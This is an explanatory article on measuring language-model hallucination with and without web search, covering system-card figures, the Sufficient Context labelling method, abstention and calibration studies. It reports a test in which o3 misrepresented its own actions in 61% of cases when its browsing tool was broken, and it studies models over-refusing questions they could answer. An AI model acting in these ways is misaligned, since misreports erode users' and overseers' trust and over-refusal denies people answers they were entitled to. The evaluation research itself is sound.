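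Browsing didn't always help on LongFact concepts. Nano's rate stayed at 0.9%, and o4-mini's rose from 2.3% to 3.1%. The charts don't show why, but o4-mini may have picked up false details from web pages or written longer answers with more specific claims.

A better model without search can also beat a worse one with it. On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors with browsing off than o3 did with browsing on.

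If the legend order is right, OpenAI's closed-book chart shows that GPT-4o had a lower error rate than gpt-5-thinking on LongFact, 1.1% against 1.4% for objects and 0.9% against 1.1% for concepts. It also shows that GPT-4o did better than its successor, gpt-5-main, on objects and biographies. The LongFact differences are a few claims in a thousand, so they don't establish that GPT-4o is more truthful. They do mean that the large improvement OpenAI describes is over o3 and o4-mini, the models it names in that comparison. These results don't show how GPT-4o would have done with browsing, because OpenAI's browsing chart omits both GPT-4o and gpt-5-main.

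The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of browsing, partly because OpenAI changed the grader's instructions when browsing was off. It told the grader to ignore claims about what information is available on the web, such as "no reliable information is available" about a person, even if they were false. This is fair to a model that couldn't search, but the same false claim could count as an error with browsing on. So the change probably lowers the closed-book error rates a little and makes the benefit of browsing look slightly smaller.

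The other problem is that search can change the number of claims. A model that writes ten claims without browsing, one of them wrong, has an error rate of 10%. If browsing leads it to write forty claims, two of them wrong, its error rate falls to 5% but the number of errors doubles. The charts for LongFact and FActScore don't include the number of claims. An evaluator also can't easily fill in the right-to-wrong table for long answers, because a claim in one answer may have no counterpart in the other.

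### Results in one setting only

OpenAI reports results for SimpleQA's short questions only without web access. gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong, gpt-5-main got 46% right and 47% wrong, and GPT-4o got 44% right and 52% wrong. The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, got 11% right and 31% wrong, so it abstained on about 58%.

The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was much larger on the long test than on the short one. Its rate of wrong answers was about an eighth lower than o3's on SimpleQA, but less than a sixth of o3's in closed-book biographies. In a long answer, a model can leave out facts it can't recall, while a short question requires one particular fact. For example, the nano model had far less factual knowledge than o3, judging by SimpleQA, yet it made about a third as many errors per claim in biographies.

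For typical ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI gives results only with browsing on. It found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, compared with 12.7% for o3, 9.6% for gpt-5-main and 12.9% for GPT-4o. The share of answers with at least one major error was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. Gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer and o3 averaged 7.7, so gpt-5-thinking didn't get its lower error rate simply by writing much less.

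Its rate of 4.5% on users' prompts is also several times higher than the 0.7% to 1.0% on LongFact and FActScore with browsing on. The graders and prompts both differed, but the gap suggests that results on the public sets may not predict what users will see.

The SimpleQA rates are shares of questions and the others are shares of claims, so one can't be subtracted from the other, even though OpenAI calls both "hallucination rate".

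Other laboratories' results can be just as hard to pair. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 puts factual questions in its chapter on honesty, and puts search, including web research tests such as BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, in its chapter on capabilities. Readers can't tell from good results in both chapters how search changed the answers to any one set of questions.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, include the closed-book AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 and the larger Mythos model both answered 93% of the questions, but Opus 5 was wrong more often. A closed-book result can't show whether search would narrow that difference by supplying facts that Opus 5 lacks.

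### GPT-5.2

OpenAI published another pair of rates in December 2025. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate of 10.9% without web access and 5.8% with it, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (techboyis, 2025), a repost of a Mashable article. Without web access, the rate was 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking.

The article doesn't give the denominator for its error rates. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the source of the figures, uses two measures for prompts like those sent to ChatGPT, the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one major error. Aigazine, a news site, identifies the 5.8% as a share of answers and puts the share of wrong claims at 0.8%, so the 10.9% is presumably a share of answers too. The system card also reports a rate below 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including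 law, finance and current events, which must be a share of claims if the overall figures are right. Comparing that rate with the 10.9% would greatly overstate the effect of browsing.

Aigazine also gives figures with web access for the two older models: 8.8% of answers for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. Taken together with the Mashable figures, these show another change in the models' order.

| Answers with a major error | Browsing off | Browsing on |
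|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-5 without browsing and worse with it. Both columns are second-hand, so this is weaker evidence than the reversal between o3 and o4-mini, but it points the same way. The improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 was 14% without browsing and 34% with it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, advertised a 30% reduction in answers with errors, measured with search on and the model's reasoning effort at the maximum. A developer who uses GPT-5.2 without search shouldn't expect as large a reduction.

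The December figures don't match those from August, either. For GPT-5 with browsing, the share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in August to 1.1% in December, while the share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions, the prompts, the grader or the version of the model must have changed in ways that affect them differently. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a much newer model, advises against comparing scores across system cards because the company's graders and datasets change. The same advice applies to comparing a closed-book figure from one card with an open-book figure from another.

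### Settings that change the result

When a model may search but doesn't have to, the evaluator should record whether it searched on each question. Suppose a model searches on 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 390 of them right (65%). It answers the other 400 from memory and gets 360 right (90%). Comparing these two rates makes search look harmful only because the model searched when the question was hard. With search off, it gets 180 of the same 600 questions right, so search added 210 right answers.

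Offering the search tool raised accuracy on the whole set from 54% to 75%. This 21-point gain is the figure a company needs when deciding whether to turn search on. Someone studying how retrieved pages affect answers needs the gain on the questions where the model used the tool, which was 35 points. A third run that forces a search on every question would show whether the model was right to rely on memory for the 400 questions it answered without searching.

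When testing a model with search on, it is best to log every error from the search tool and rerun the affected questions. In one test, OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tool and counted how often models misrepresented what they had done. o3 did so in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. If a search engine goes down during an evaluation, a model like o3 may report findings from pages it never received, and the evaluator would then count closed-book guesses as open-book errors.

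An evaluator should set a fixed limit on searches, because a model allowed to search twenty times can recover from a bad first query. The evaluator should record the limit, the number of searches the model made, and its reasoning effort. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card has separate sections on how results on search tasks vary with effort and with several agents working together. A single score for "the model with search" would not show these differences.

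The grader's search limit can also affect the results. OpenAI told its grader to use no more than three searches per claim. If a model finds a true but obscure fact on its tenth search, a grader that stops at three may be unable to confirm it.

Even if every model uses the same search engine, as in the FACTS tests, that engine can return different pages a month later. The evaluator should run both settings within a few days of each other and save the pages the model read, because otherwise nobody can check whether an error came from the page or the model. SimpleQA uses questions whose answers are meant to stay the same over time, which helps keep the reference answers correct but doesn't stop the search results from changing.

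Models also change, sometimes under the same name. *HalluLens* gives GPT-4o an accuracy below 40% on SimpleQA, while OpenAI gives it 44% in the GPT-5 card. The card's comparison figures for live models come from their latest versions. A four-point difference is larger than many reported differences between models, so the exact version is worth recording with the date. Set-up mistakes are another reason to keep good records. In September 2026, OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

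The web may also contain the answer key, as with TruthfulQA. Wei and colleagues published SimpleQA on GitHub, a public code and data site, so a model could score higher with search because it found the leaked answers. For a test on laboratory protocols, OpenAI removes a list of blocked websites from the search results and uses a classifier to look for cheating in each model's browsing records. Anthropic publishes a list of the sites it blocks for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

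A list of blocked sites will miss copies of the questions on sites nobody thought of. The evaluator can search the saved pages for the exact wording of each question and exclude any question found there from both runs. Excluding it from only the search-on run would mean the two runs used different questions.

### When SimpleQA becomes too easy

SimpleQA is hard for models working from memory, partly because Wei and colleagues collected its questions adversarially against GPT-4, favouring questions it got wrong. This lowers the closed-book scores of GPT-4 and probably of models with similar gaps in their knowledge, so SimpleQA exaggerates how much search would help those models on an ordinary set of questions.

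With search, the same questions are much easier. Each has a single, unchanging answer that the question writers supported with evidence, so a competent search will usually find a page containing it. The remaining errors increasingly come from flaws in the test. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, a system that always found the truth would score 97%, and one that scored 96% could hardly improve its score. SimpleQA with search is probably near this limit, so it is a poor way to compare two good search systems, though it still separates closed-book models well.

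*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed mistaken and ambiguous questions from a number of older benchmarks and checked every remaining model error by hand. On eight of the benchmarks, at least three-quarters of the errors originally counted against models were due to faults in the benchmark. On others, the share was close to zero. SimpleQA wasn't among the benchmarks studied, so these figures don't transfer to it. Nearly all the models still made some real mistakes on the cleaned sets, so an evaluator can't assume that the last few errors all come from bad labels.

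Incorrect labels are especially damaging in a paired test. Suppose the reference answer to a question is a common misconception. A model that repeats it from memory counts as right. If the model finds the correct answer with search on, it counts as wrong, and the table records an error caused by search even though search corrected the answer. Because few answers usually change from right to wrong (only 4 in the invented example), the evaluator can check each one against the saved pages before attributing the change to a search error.

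## Labelling whether the retrieved text can answer the question

A model that has retrieved text can still answer wrongly, either because the text lacks the necessary information or because the model misuses text that contains it, for example by reading the wrong row of a list. A better search engine can help only with the first problem. An evaluator can tell the two apart by labelling the retrieved text for each question as sufficient or insufficient, without looking at the model's answer.

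Suppose the labels for the invented model that got 70 of 100 questions right with search on come out like this:

| | Sufficient text | Insufficient text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Abstained | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Wrong | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Ten of the model's 15 wrong answers were to questions where the retrieved text was sufficient. The model was wrong more often when the text was insufficient (25% of questions, compared with 12.5%), but there were only 20 such questions, compared with 80 with sufficient text. If the search engine had always found sufficient text, and the model had done as well on those 20 questions as on the other 80, wrong answers would have fallen only from 15 to 12 or 13. Better retrieval also wouldn't prevent the six abstentions with sufficient text, which are probably over-refusals.

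### What counts as sufficient

The label comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025. *Sufficient Context* defines a context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, even if it isn't true. A text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialised knowledge that the text leaves out.

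A text can be about the right subject and still be insufficient to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example in which the "Page Not Found" error is supposedly named after room 404 at a laboratory, and the question is which laboratory. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and lists its common causes is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient.

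Sufficiency also differs from entailment, an older test of whether a text supports a particular answer, here the reference answer *A* to *Q*. A text is sufficient if it gives any answer to *Q*, so a text that entails *A* is always sufficient, but a sufficient text may give a different answer. If the reference answer to the Rosenblatt question were mistakenly "John Hopfield", a correct list of recipients would fail the entailment test but still be sufficient.

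Joren and colleagues add rules for harder cases. A reader may combine facts from the text in up to four steps, or hops, but may not assume a link that the text doesn't contain. If the text contains only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. The text would be sufficient if it also contained the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

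When a question is ambiguous, the text has to resolve the ambiguity as well as supply the answer. "Bob lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient. A text with several possible answers can also be sufficient. If it says that one Bob, from New York, plays basketball and another, from California, plays volleyball, it is sufficient for "What sport does Bob play?" because it gives the answer for each Bob.

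These two rules can conflict. If the Rosenblatt question omits the year, a list of recipients fails the rule for ambiguous questions, but it passes the rule for texts with several answers because it gives the answer for every year. Anyone writing a labelling guide should decide in advance which rule takes priority.

### The automatic rater

Labelling thousands of texts by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model receives the question, the text and one worked example. It first lists the smaller questions it would need to answer, including any about arithmetic or unstated assumptions, then answers them and gives a label. In the worked example, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text is sufficient because it names the British Railways Board as the publisher and gives its years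 of operation as 1963 to 2001.

To check the rater, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 cases by hand. They made the cases hard, for instance by including insufficient texts that mention the person or thing in the question. They also tested four alternatives, including FLAMe, a smaller model trained to grade text, and TRUE-NLI, a model trained to detect entailment. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall, which imply 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient cases.

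| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Wrongly labelled sufficient | Wrongly labelled insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with an example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| FLAMe | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| TRUE-NLI | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Checking whether the reference answer appears in the text | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

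As expected from the definitions, TRUE-NLI rarely accepted an insufficient text but rejected many sufficient ones. The best rater's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need the reference answer, so a working system can use it on real users' questions. An evaluator who already has the answers could start with the simple text check, which takes almost no computation and was right about 80% of the time.

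The 93% figure comes from 107 correct labels out of 115, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 96%. The cases came from four question sets, and only one of them, FreshQA, was among the three that Joren and colleagues later analysed. An evaluator using a different kind of question should label a sample by hand and measure the rater's errors on it.

In the printed prompt for FLAMe, the descriptions of the two labels are swapped, so "sufficient" means that the documents are not sufficient. The prompts are therefore worth checking closely before reuse.

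### How often standard tests supply enough text

Joren and colleagues applied the rater to 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and to 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique, many of which require combining several facts. They cut every text off at 6,000 tokens.

The rater labelled 77.4% of the FreshQA texts sufficient, compared with 44.6% for Musique and about 44% for HotpotQA. FreshQA's texts come from web pages that people chose because they support the answers, while a retrieval program chose the five passages for each HotpotQA question. Allowing 10,000 tokens made almost no difference to these shares. The share also varied within HotpotQA, where it was over 88% for the training questions, twice as high as for the development questions that Joren and colleagues used for the test.

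The Musique figure is surprisingly low, given that the dataset supplies 20 passages with each question and the questions came from the subset marked answerable. Either many of the passages are less complete than the dataset's makers intended, or the rater missed some long chains of facts. The hand-labelled cases don't show which explanation is right, because none came from Musique.

### Right answers from insufficient text

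The main tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model. All four date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the percentages are not a guide to current models.

Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) report in their slides on the paper that sufficient text raised the share of correct answers by 20 to 40 percentage points. But when the models failed with sufficient text, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some of the answers marked wrong agreed with the text but not with the reference answer. In other cases, the model had all the facts but didn't combine them properly, and in many cases Joren and colleagues couldn't identify the cause.

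The three larger models also answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think the models already knew most of these answers from training. GPT-4o, for example, answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any text. Yet some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer closed-book, and they describe several other causes without counting them:

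- A yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year, gives a guess an even chance. A question about which of two bands has more members does too.
- The text may supply part of the answer and the model the rest. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to know those already.
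- If a question has several readings, the model may happen to choose the one that the reference answer assumes.
- The rater may have wrongly labelled the text insufficient, or the grader may have wrongly marked the answer correct.

Rater errors could matter more than the 93% accuracy suggests. If the rater made mistakes at the same rates as on the hand-labelled cases, about 5% of the Musique texts it called insufficient would be sufficient. For FreshQA the figure would be about 23%. Most FreshQA texts are sufficient, so mislabelling even a small share of them would make up a large part of the insufficient group. The rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also graded the answers and was one of the models tested, so its mistakes in these three roles may be related.

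A correct answer from insufficient text is often "true but unsupported", even though the models in this experiment were instructed to use only the search results.

### Whether retrieval reduces abstention

Joren and colleagues report that the models abstained less when given retrieved text. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that any text at all makes a model more confident, and so more likely to answer wrongly when it should abstain.

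These figures are weak evidence. The paper names a dataset for only one of them, Gemini's 100%, which comes from FreshQA. One FreshQA question asks how many food allergens need mandatory labelling in the United States, and the answer became nine when sesame joined the list in 2023. Abstaining on questions like this is reasonable for a model without search, and answering is reasonable once it has current web pages. If the paper's table of correct answers is right, Claude's 52% can't be a rate for a whole dataset, because it and the share of correct answers would add up to more than 100%. It may cover only some of the questions, in which case comparing it with the 84.1% would mean comparing results on different sets of questions.

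The prompts are another problem. The larger models' open-book prompt required an accurate, concise answer using only the search results and didn't mention abstaining. The paper doesn't print their closed-book prompt. The only closed-book prompt it prints, for smaller models, includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. If the larger models received a similar instruction, they were invited to abstain only in the closed-book run. If they received the open-book prompt without any search results, they couldn't follow its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) acknowledges a similar mismatch in its own closed-book comparison.

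The smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, provide a fairer test because both of their prompts invited "I don't know" in the same words. The last column below is calculated from the published rates. Each cell gives the closed-book figure, then the open-book figure.

| Model and questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Musique | 2.8 → 19.6% | 76.4 → 53.6% | 20.8 → 26.8% | 21 → 33% |
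| Llama, HotpotQA | 18.8 → 36.8% | 57.0 → 40.4% | 24.2 → 22.8% | 30 → 36% |
| Mistral, Musique | 6.6 → 28.8% | 29.8 → 11.8% | 63.6 → 59.4% | 68 → 83% |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 32.0 → 46.6% | 7.6 → 9.2% | 60.4 → 44.2% | 89 → 83% |

Abstention fell in three of the four comparisons, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on the prompts. Wrong answers rose in only one comparison when measured as a share of all questions, but in three when measured by the Omniscience rate.

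Rashtchian and Juan report a larger increase for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. In the paper's appendix, the closed-book bars cover whole datasets, while the insufficient-text bars cover only the questions for which retrieval failed. If the 10.2% is also for a whole dataset, some of the increase may come from comparing all the questions with a harder subset. Comparing Gemma's error rates with and without the text on that subset alone would avoid this.

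### Results from newer models

Newer benchmarks test whether models abstain when retrieved text falls short, but they use their own questions and definitions, so they don't replicate these percentages. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave ten models questions that each came with a short scenario, and found an average correct abstention rate of 50.9% on those the models should decline. Without the scenarios, the rate rose to 57.4%, while the models attempted almost the same share of the answerable questions. Testing models on bare questions could therefore make them look more cautious than they would be with the longer messages that real users send.

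The retrieval method also mattered. For one model in *DeclineCraft*, Command A, switching from a keyword search to a search based on similarity of meaning lowered the rate of correct abstention from 77.3% to 68.3% but raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.5%.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. Some abstained even when the evidence was sufficient. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open model, did so in 12% of cases on average, and smaller models tended to do so more often.

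Retrieval can make newer models more cautious. In *MuninAI* (2026), supplying a fixed set of five research abstracts raised one model's abstention rate from 22.6% to 74.9%. The drop in abstention that Joren and colleagues describe is therefore not a general rule, and evaluators need to measure whether retrieval raises or lowers abstention for their own model, prompt and retriever.

### Using the label to decide when to answer

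The simplest way to use the label is to make the system abstain whenever the text is insufficient. In the invented results, this would remove five wrong answers and six correct ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.2 times the credit for a correct one. Rashtchian and colleagues reject this rule because their models often answered correctly even when the text was insufficient.

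Instead, Joren and colleagues combine the label with the model's confidence in a logistic regression, a formula that turns several inputs into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 \times \text{confidence} + w_2 \times \text{sufficient})}}$$

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the weights come from training on graded answers. The system gives the model's answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains.

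Suppose the weights are −2, 4 and 1, and the threshold is 0.7. An answer with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.80 if the text is sufficient and 0.60 if it isn't, so the system gives it only in the first case. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.83 even if the text is insufficient, so the system gives it either way. The required confidence is about 0.46 with sufficient text and 0.71 without it.

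Joren and colleagues estimated the confidence of Gemini and GPT-4o by asking each model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. For Gemma, they sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct, which would be expensive in a working product. They used FLAMe to label sufficiency because it is cheaper to run than Gemini.

They then compared the combined score with confidence alone at the same coverage. On HotpotQA, adding the label raised Gemini's attempted accuracy by more than 5% at a coverage of about 70%, and Gemma's by more than 10% when it answered only the questions with the highest scores. For Gemma on Musique, the label's regression weight was zero, so adding it made no difference. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy there, 18.4%, which meant that the prediction relied almost entirely on confidence.

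The way FLAMe processes long texts may have contributed. It rates pieces of 1,600 tokens separately and counts the whole text as sufficient if any one piece is. Musique's questions all combine several facts, and if those facts are in different pieces, FLAMe can label the text insufficient even though it contains them all.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train Llama and Mistral to abstain. They took 2,000 training questions and changed the answers to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient text. The training didn't work. On Musique, Mistral's abstention rate fell from 11.8% before the training to 2.2% after, and its wrong-answer rate rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. One possible reason is that they kept the version of the model that got the most answers right, and selecting by accuracy alone favours a model that guesses.

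### What the label leaves out

A label that marks text only as sufficient or insufficient can give the same value to texts that models respond to very differently. In the legal questions of *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models refused 95.0% of the time when the passages were random, but only about 74% to 77% of the time when three of the retrieval methods found passages on the right topic that lacked the answer. Both kinds of passage are insufficient, so an evaluator who compares two search engines by their share of sufficient texts would miss this difference.

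A third label can help with texts that give most of the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses "borderline" in an audit of 200 cases whose text the researchers had deliberately degraded. They found 4% of the texts insufficient and the rest either sufficient or borderline. Reporting borderline cases separately lets readers see how much a result depends on the evaluator's threshold for sufficiency.

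More labels of this kind won't show whether a text is true. The award list with the misprint for 2010, for example, counts as sufficient. An evaluator with a reference answer can separately label whether the text agrees with it, but a system answering a real user has no reference answer. With the weights above, "John Hopfield" at a confidence of 0.6 would score below the threshold if the list stopped at 2009. The misprinted list would raise the score to 0.80, and the system would give the user the false answer.

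## Adding irrelevant, missing or false evidence on purpose

Search tends to fail on hard questions, so questions with insufficient text are often ones the model would have found difficult anyway. Comparing them with questions that had sufficient text mixes the effect of the text with the difficulty of the question. An evaluator can separate the two by choosing the passages instead of using search results, and having the model answer each question several times with the same instructions but different passages.

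### Building the conditions

For the Rosenblatt question, with five passages each time, the conditions could look like this:

| Condition | Passages | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No text | None | What the model knows, and how often it abstains closed-book |
| Helpful | A correct list of recipients and four passages about other awards | Whether the model finds the answer and uses it |
| Irrelevant | Five passages about IEEE awards and neural networks, none naming the 2010 recipient | Whether the model abstains, and whether it gives up an answer it knew |
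| False | A list with John Hopfield in the row for 2010 and four passages about other awards | Whether the model accepts the false answer, keeps its own or abstains |

Some papers call the irrelevant condition "missing evidence", because nothing in the passages answers the question. The passages should still look like search results, because random passages make the test too easy, as happened with the legal questions described earlier. The evaluator can search for the question, take the highest-ranked passages and discard any that contain the answer or another name for it. Each condition should also have the same number of passages, of similar length and in random order, so that differences between conditions don't come from the length of the prompt or the position of the answer.

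False passages take the most care because a clumsy change is easy to spot. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* describes a program that replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name of the same type. It once replaced "National Broadcasting Company" with "Pakistan Navy" but left the abbreviation "(NBC)" next to it. In another passage, it replaced the Dutch Empire with the Samuel Adams Brewery as Indonesia's opponent in a war. A manual check of 200 altered passages found that 13% contained nonsensical replacements like the brewery. Rejecting such a passage doesn't show that a model would notice a believable error.

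### Helpful and irrelevant passages in set numbers

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), Zhou, Huang and colleagues combined set numbers of helpful and irrelevant passages. They tested open models with about 7 billion parameters, using Alibaba's Qwen for Chinese questions and Meta's Llama for English ones because each had more knowledge in that language. Each question could be answered with a simple fact from a single passage. The irrelevant passages came from a search that matched both wording and meaning.

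Zhou and colleagues first sorted the questions into four groups, from "highly known" to "unknown", by how reliably each model answered them without passages. They decided that a model should answer the questions in the top two groups. The over-refusal rate is the share of those questions on which the model abstains.

With no passages, Qwen abstained on 2.7% of all questions and its over-refusal rate was zero. With ten irrelevant passages, it abstained on 36.3% and its over-refusal rate was 35.5%. Replacing one of the ten with a helpful passage brought both rates to zero. The published rates fit a set of 300 questions, 152 of which Qwen should have answered, and they imply these counts:

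| | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One helpful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions, correct | 119 | 22 | 150 |
| Known questions, abstained | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Known questions, wrong | 33 | 76 | 2 |
| Other questions, correct | 1 | 10 | 109 |
| Other questions, abstained | 8 | 55 | 0 |
| Other questions, wrong | 139 | 83 | 39 |

When given irrelevant passages, Qwen gave 97 fewer correct answers to questions it knew. It abstained on 54 more of these questions and answered 43 more wrongly, so over-refusal explains only part of the drop. On the other questions, the same passages helped somewhat, reducing wrong answers from 139 to 83.

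With ten irrelevant passages, Qwen's correct answers fell from 120 to 32, but its wrong answers also fell slightly, from 172 to 159. An evaluator who looked only at the wrong-answer rate would conclude that the passages had helped. The Omniscience hallucination rate is even more misleading here. It was 96% with no passages, 59% with ten irrelevant ones and 100% with a helpful one, although Qwen did best with the helpful passage. The rate reached 100% because Qwen never abstained in that condition.

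The share of correct answers depended on whether the model was given at least one helpful passage. Adding more brought no significant gain, at least for these short factual questions.

Whether over-refusal is a mistake depends on the instructions. A model told to use only the passages is following instructions when it abstains on a question it could answer from memory. If the instructions also allow it to use its own knowledge, those 54 abstentions deprive the user of answers the model could have given.

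### Calibration with irrelevant passages

Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibration gets worse when every passage is irrelevant, but this depends on how they measured confidence. They tried nine methods. Four asked the model to state its confidence, and the other five sampled several answers and measured how far they agreed or resembled each other. These are the Brier scores for four of the nine, where lower is better:

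| Method and language | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One helpful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Stated confidence, Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |
| Entropy of sampled answers, English | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 |
| Entropy of sampled answers, Chinese | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.093 |
| Agreement of sampled answers, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
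| Agreement of sampled answers, Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Similarity of sampled answers, English | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.289 |
| Similarity of sampled answers, Chinese | 0.247 | 0.282 | 0.299 |

On the English set, adding ten irrelevant passages improved the score for all four kinds of stated confidence and worsened it for all five kinds of sampling. Across both languages, the score improved in nine of eighteen comparisons and worsened in the other nine. Zhou and colleagues based their conclusion on the methods that measure agreement, which performed best overall, but relying on stated confidence would have led to the opposite conclusion.

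These scores also leave out abstentions. Qwen answered about 191 of 300 questions with ten irrelevant passages and 292 with no passages, so the two columns cover different sets of questions. Qwen's Brier score that accounts for abstentions rose from 0.245 with no passages to 0.325 with ten irrelevant ones, and fell to 0.079 with one helpful passage.

Even the large improvement with a helpful passage doesn't prove that the model is better at judging its own answers, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 97% of the time and always gives 100% confidence scores 0.03. The helpful passage made Llama and Qwen much more accurate, which would have lowered their scores even if their confidence was no more informative.

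The models were strongly overconfident with ten irrelevant passages, but with one helpful passage they tended to be underconfident, except on questions in the "unknown" group. Applying a single correction to both conditions, such as lowering every confidence by a fixed amount, would therefore reduce the error in one and increase it in the other.

### Training a model to abstain

Zhou and colleagues tested how a model trained to abstain behaves when it is given documents. In R-tuning, an existing method, the developer finds questions that the model gets wrong and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". The training examples contain no documents.

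Zhou and colleagues compared this with training on examples that contained passages. In one version, every passage was irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model already knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't. In another, every passage was helpful, and the target was always the correct answer. The table gives Qwen's results with no passages, with ten irrelevant passages, and with one helpful and nine irrelevant passages, in that order. "Good outcomes" are correct answers plus abstentions on questions that Qwen didn't know.

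| Training | Over-refusal rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 35.5 → 0% | 42.7 → 29.0 → 86.3% |
| R-tuning, no passages | 10.5 → 67.8 → 6.6% | 45.7 → 45.7 → 83.0% |
| With irrelevant passages | 3.9 → 27.0 → 17.1% | 48.7 → 62.0 → 78.7% |
| With helpful passages | 0 → 0 → 0% | 44.3 → 40.0 → 82.7% |

R-tuning looks reasonable in a closed-book test, where it raised Qwen's good outcomes by three percentage points and led the model to abstain on about a tenth of the questions it knew. When given ten irrelevant passages, the trained model abstained on two-thirds of the questions it knew. It still had more good outcomes than untrained Qwen (45.7% against 29.0%), but mostly because it abstained on 72% of all the questions. It answered about 25 of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 32 for untrained Qwen.

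Training with irrelevant passages worked much better in that condition but was the worst choice when a helpful passage was present, apparently because Qwen had learned to ignore even helpful passages. The model trained with helpful passages never abstained. With ten irrelevant passages, however, it had a better Brier score (0.204) than the model trained to abstain in that case (0.216), so its confidence could still help a separate program decide when to withhold an answer.

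Zhou and colleagues built such a program. It first measures the model's uncertainty without passages, and then how much the passages change it. It uses both measurements to choose between relying on the model's memory, on the passages or on neither. The program can abstain only if it can rely on neither, and it then decides by comparing the uncertainty with a threshold.

With ten irrelevant passages, untrained models using an ordinary uncertainty threshold had an over-refusal rate of 77.0% and a good-outcome rate of 43.7%. The two-stage program cut over-refusal to 28.2% and raised good outcomes to 52.3%. For models trained with irrelevant passages, it cut over-refusal from 46.2% to 17.6% and raised good outcomes from 67.3% to 72.9%. This test favors the program, though, because a system that falls back on memory loses nothing when every passage is useless. The program also has to run the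 model both with and without passages for each question.

### Memory against a false passage

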